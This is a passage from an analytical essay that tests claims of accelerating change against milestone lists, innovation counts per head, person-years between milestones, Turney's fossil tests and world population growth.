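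The list is also less crowded towards the present than the short milestone lists. If events were accelerating towards Korotayev's date of 2029, the list should have 4.4 times as many per year in 2000 as in 1900. If events happened at a steady rate and the forgetting rule with a 34-year plateau applied to a book published in 2004, it should have 3.6 times as many. Huebner's curve gives only 1.4 times as many. The comparison is rough, since he chose a curve that must eventually fall, but it suggests that the steep rise in short lists over the last century depends on how their authors choose their few events.

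### Why the rate per head might fall

The limited size of a reference book could cause a decline in innovations per head even if people were as inventive as before. If the editors had room for the same number of events from every year of the twentieth century, regardless of what happened in it, events per head would fall by 73 percent because population grew 3.8-fold. That is slightly more than the decline Huebner found. A constant rate per head would have required 3.8 times as many entries for 2000 as for 1900.

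The choice of population matters too. Huebner acknowledges that much of the population growth took place in poor countries that contributed little to new technology. Modis's *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005) identifies the issue in its abstract as a declining share of "innovation-producing individuals" in the world's population. That share could decline even if each innovator produced as much as before.

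Huebner partly avoided both problems by counting patents. The US Patent Office has counted its patents since it opened in 1790, so nobody has to remember them or judge their importance. Patents granted to US residents per capita peaked in 1916. But patents vary widely in value, and their number also depends on the law and on how readily inventors apply. The rate was also rising noticeably again in the 1990s, the last decade of the series.

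Innovation may also have become harder. Webster (2017) summarises a paper by Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and colleagues, who argue that productivity growth has been low or declining since the 1940s although the number of researchers has increased. *Where's Today's Beethoven* quotes an assessment that scientists produce the most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate, despite a vast increase in time and money. If the rate of breakthroughs is constant while the population grows, the rate per person falls, which would give Huebner's result even if no limit were approaching.

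Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) reports that the futurist John Smart disputed Huebner's conclusion, arguing that much innovation now happens inside machines, where people don't see it. Huebner replied that an innovation too obscure for historians of technology to notice is probably minor. His reply assumes that historians notice important innovations within a few years, but the delays in awarding Nobel Prizes give some reason to doubt this. A review quoted in MetaFilter's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) suggests instead that people lose interest in new technology as it satisfies more of their needs.

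Modis took a position between the two. According to *A dark age of Innovation* (2005), he agreed with Huebner that exponential change can't continue, but expected a long, slow decline that would mirror technology's rise.

### Milestones per person

If more people produce more milestones, a list should have more entries near the present even when its author has no recency bias. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), the writer Scott Alexander makes a similar argument, which he says is loosely based on one by the philosopher Toby Ord.

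Alexander was answering the essayist Freddie deBoer, who thinks people should be suspicious of any claim that they live in an especially important time. DeBoer assumes that humanity will last 300,000 years. A 100-year life covers only 0.03 percent of that, so it seems unlikely to include the most important period. Alexander objects that this treats every year as equally likely to contain a great event. That assumption works for asteroid strikes, but the chance of a great playwright appearing should depend on how many people are alive. For inventions, he thinks the chance should depend on technological and economic growth.

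The table uses Alexander's figures to show how many great events to expect in deBoer's lifetime so far, a little over 40 years, if history has contained 100 of them.

| What the events are spread evenly over | Share in deBoer's lifetime | Expected events out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| People who have ever lived | 7% | 7 |
| Proportional growth in world output | 20% | 20 |
| Absolute growth in world output | 66% | 66 |

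(The 7 percent is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today, which is slightly lower than the share who were alive at some point in those 40 years.)

Alexander prefers proportional to absolute growth. If the Agricultural Revolution raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 and a new tractor raises one from 10,000 to 10,100, the tractor adds slightly more grain but is clearly not the greater advance. Using both productivity and output, he estimates about a 15 percent chance that the most important advance in history so far falls within deBoer's lifetime.

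We can apply the same reasoning to the end of Modis's 2026 list. The table shows the length of each gap multiplied by a rounded estimate of the average world population during it. A billion people living for ten years count as 10 billion person-years.

| Gap between milestones | Years | Average population | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 287 | 0.65 billion | 187 billion |
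| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 103 | 1.25 billion | 129 billion |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy, DNA and transistor | 46 | 2.0 billion | 92 billion |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and transistor to internet | 46 | 3.9 billion | 179 billion |
| Internet to AI | 28 | 6.9 billion | 193 billion |

The gaps shrink tenfold in years, but in person-years the last gap is about as long as the first. Even if every milestone belongs on the list, population growth is enough to explain why milestones have come closer together since the Renaissance. On this view, the crowding is real, but explaining it requires no law by which progress speeds itself up.

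The table shows only that population growth is enough to explain the apparent acceleration. World population followed a hyperbola until the 1960s, and a list shaped by the equal-memory rule follows one too. An author who merely forgot older events could therefore produce nearly the same person-year figures.

In Murray's data, the correlation between world population and the number of significant figures over the centuries was 0.98. Any two quantities that grow steeply over the same centuries will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. When Murray compared countries in 1900, the correlation between population and the number of significant scientists was only 0.12. If population alone determined the number of scientists, the most populous countries should have had the most.

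A more careful version of the argument would count only people with the education, money and contacts to contribute, whose number has probably grown faster than the population. Huebner notes that US education spending per head, adjusted for inflation, grew about sixfold between 1949 and 2001, while the population nearly doubled. If milestones were proportional to education spending, they should have become much more frequent than the table suggests.

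The growth version can't fully explain why inventions such as the steam engine arrived when they did, because proportional growth in output is partly a result of those inventions. If output doubles at regular intervals, this version also predicts evenly spaced milestones. It predicts shrinking gaps only while the growth rate is rising, and that rise would still need an explanation.

### Turney's fossil tests

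In *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (1999), the computer scientist Peter Turney believed that both biological and cultural evolution were accelerating. He recognized, however, that a count of innovations couldn't prove it, because the recent record is better, the number of human innovators has grown, and a count needs an objective threshold of importance.

Turney expected acceleration because of a computer model in which a population becomes better at evolving. Each of the 2,000 simulated individuals had 50 traits, and each trait had a switch that determined whether it could mutate. The switches did not affect an individual's fitness, but the environment changed after every 8,000 births, and lineages with more traits free to mutate could adapt faster. Over five million births, the share of traits free to mutate rose from half to about 95 percent, and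 the population improved more in each period between changes.

Turney proposed three tests of whether evolution is accelerating in the real world, none of which requires counting innovations. If it is accelerating, life should spread into sterile territory at an increasing rate and recover faster from successive catastrophes such as mass extinctions, and species should last for shorter and shorter times because new competitors replace them sooner.

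These tests avoid the need to decide which innovations matter, but measuring the spread into new territory still requires deciding what counts as a new territory. Dry land and the air are obvious choices, but caves and hot springs are less clear. The dates also come from first appearances in the record, which tend to be too recent.

Measured recovery times after mass extinctions depend on how precisely researchers can date fossils. Suppose they could date fossils only to within 1 percent of their age. They couldn't measure a recovery shorter than about 2.5 million years after the extinction 252 million years ago, or shorter than about 0.7 million years after the one 66 million years ago. Even if life had recovered within half a million years both times, the later recovery could look faster. Better dates would reduce this effect, but recoveries would still be hard to compare because there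 are few mass extinctions and they differed in severity.

Species lifetimes are the most promising of the three measures, because a better fossil record for recent periods should make the lifetimes of recent species look longer. Where fossils are plentiful, palaeontologists are more likely to find some from near the beginning and end of a species' existence. If recent species still seemed to have shorter lifetimes, the better record would probably not be the cause. Researchers would have to avoid counting the ages of living species as complete lifetimes, however, because that would make recent species look short-lived.

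Fossil evidence suggests the opposite for larger groups. In 1982 the palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that, outside mass extinctions, marine families had died out at a declining rate since the Cambrian. This doesn't settle the question for species. A family survives until its last species dies, so families with more species can last longer even if each species is replaced sooner. But the finding doesn't support the idea that replacement has sped up in general.

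Turney also suggested looking at the lifetimes of technologies, though he admitted that technologies don't form species and that one would have to correct for population growth. He mentioned single measures too, such as the speed of computers, whose doubling time had fallen from about two years to 18 months. Such measures need no list of milestones, but a researcher who chooses computers because they improved quickly has selected the evidence much as the author of a list does. Turney also warned that a measure may stop being appropriate when a new kind of technology replaces the old one.

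### Population and output

World population is a broader check because it includes everyone, whether or not historians consider them important. There are no censuses from 10,000 BC, so the early figures are rough. Researchers infer them from the amount of usable land, the density of settlements and the number of people that hunting or early farming could support. These inputs are partly assumed, and estimates for the same date can differ several-fold.

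The acceleration is far too large for such errors to explain. If 4 million people were alive 12,000 years ago and 8 billion are alive now, the population has grown by an average of about 0.06 percent a year. If the early figure were ten times too high, the average would be 0.08 percent, and if it were ten times too low, 0.04 percent. Population grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1900 to 2000, by Huebner's figures.

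A simple feedback could explain this pattern. If more people produce more inventions, and inventions such as irrigation allow the land to feed more people, then the growth rate rises with the number of people, N. In symbols,

dN/dt = N² / C

where C is a constant. The solution is N = C/(t* − t), the same hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to the milestone lists. The acceleration would then be real and would have an ordinary cause. If people produced milestones at a constant rate per head, the milestones would converge on the same date as the population.

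Economic output also accelerated, but for most of history it is not an independent check. Hardly anyone measured the output of whole countries before modern times, so economists often assume that income per head stayed close to what people needed to survive. Early output is then little more than the population estimate multiplied by a constant, and any acceleration in population also appears in output.

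Modern output figures use far more data but require judgement of a different kind. In the series Huebner uses, income per head rises from $850 in 1900 to $8,175 in 2000, after adjusting for prices. To compare the two years, economists must decide how much better off people are when they can buy antibiotics or computers, which nobody could buy in 1900. Assigning a higher value to new goods produces faster measured growth. So the judgements about the importance of recent inventions that critics question in milestone lists can also affect output figures.

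The acceleration also ends in the population series. The growth rate peaked in 1963, at a little over 2 percent a year, and has since fallen below 1 percent. If population had followed a hyperbola that passed through the 1900 figure and became infinite in November 2026, von Foerster's date, it would have reached 7.7 billion in 2000 and about 30 billion in 2020. There were actually 6.12 billion people in 2000 and fewer than 8 billion in 2020. People had fewer children even though technology could have supported more, so the feedback between people and inventions no longer drove population growth.

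If milestones depend on the number of people, they should stop converging too once the population stops growing. The five gaps in the person-years table average about 156 billion person-years. At a steady population of 8 billion, that would mean one milestone roughly every 20 years.
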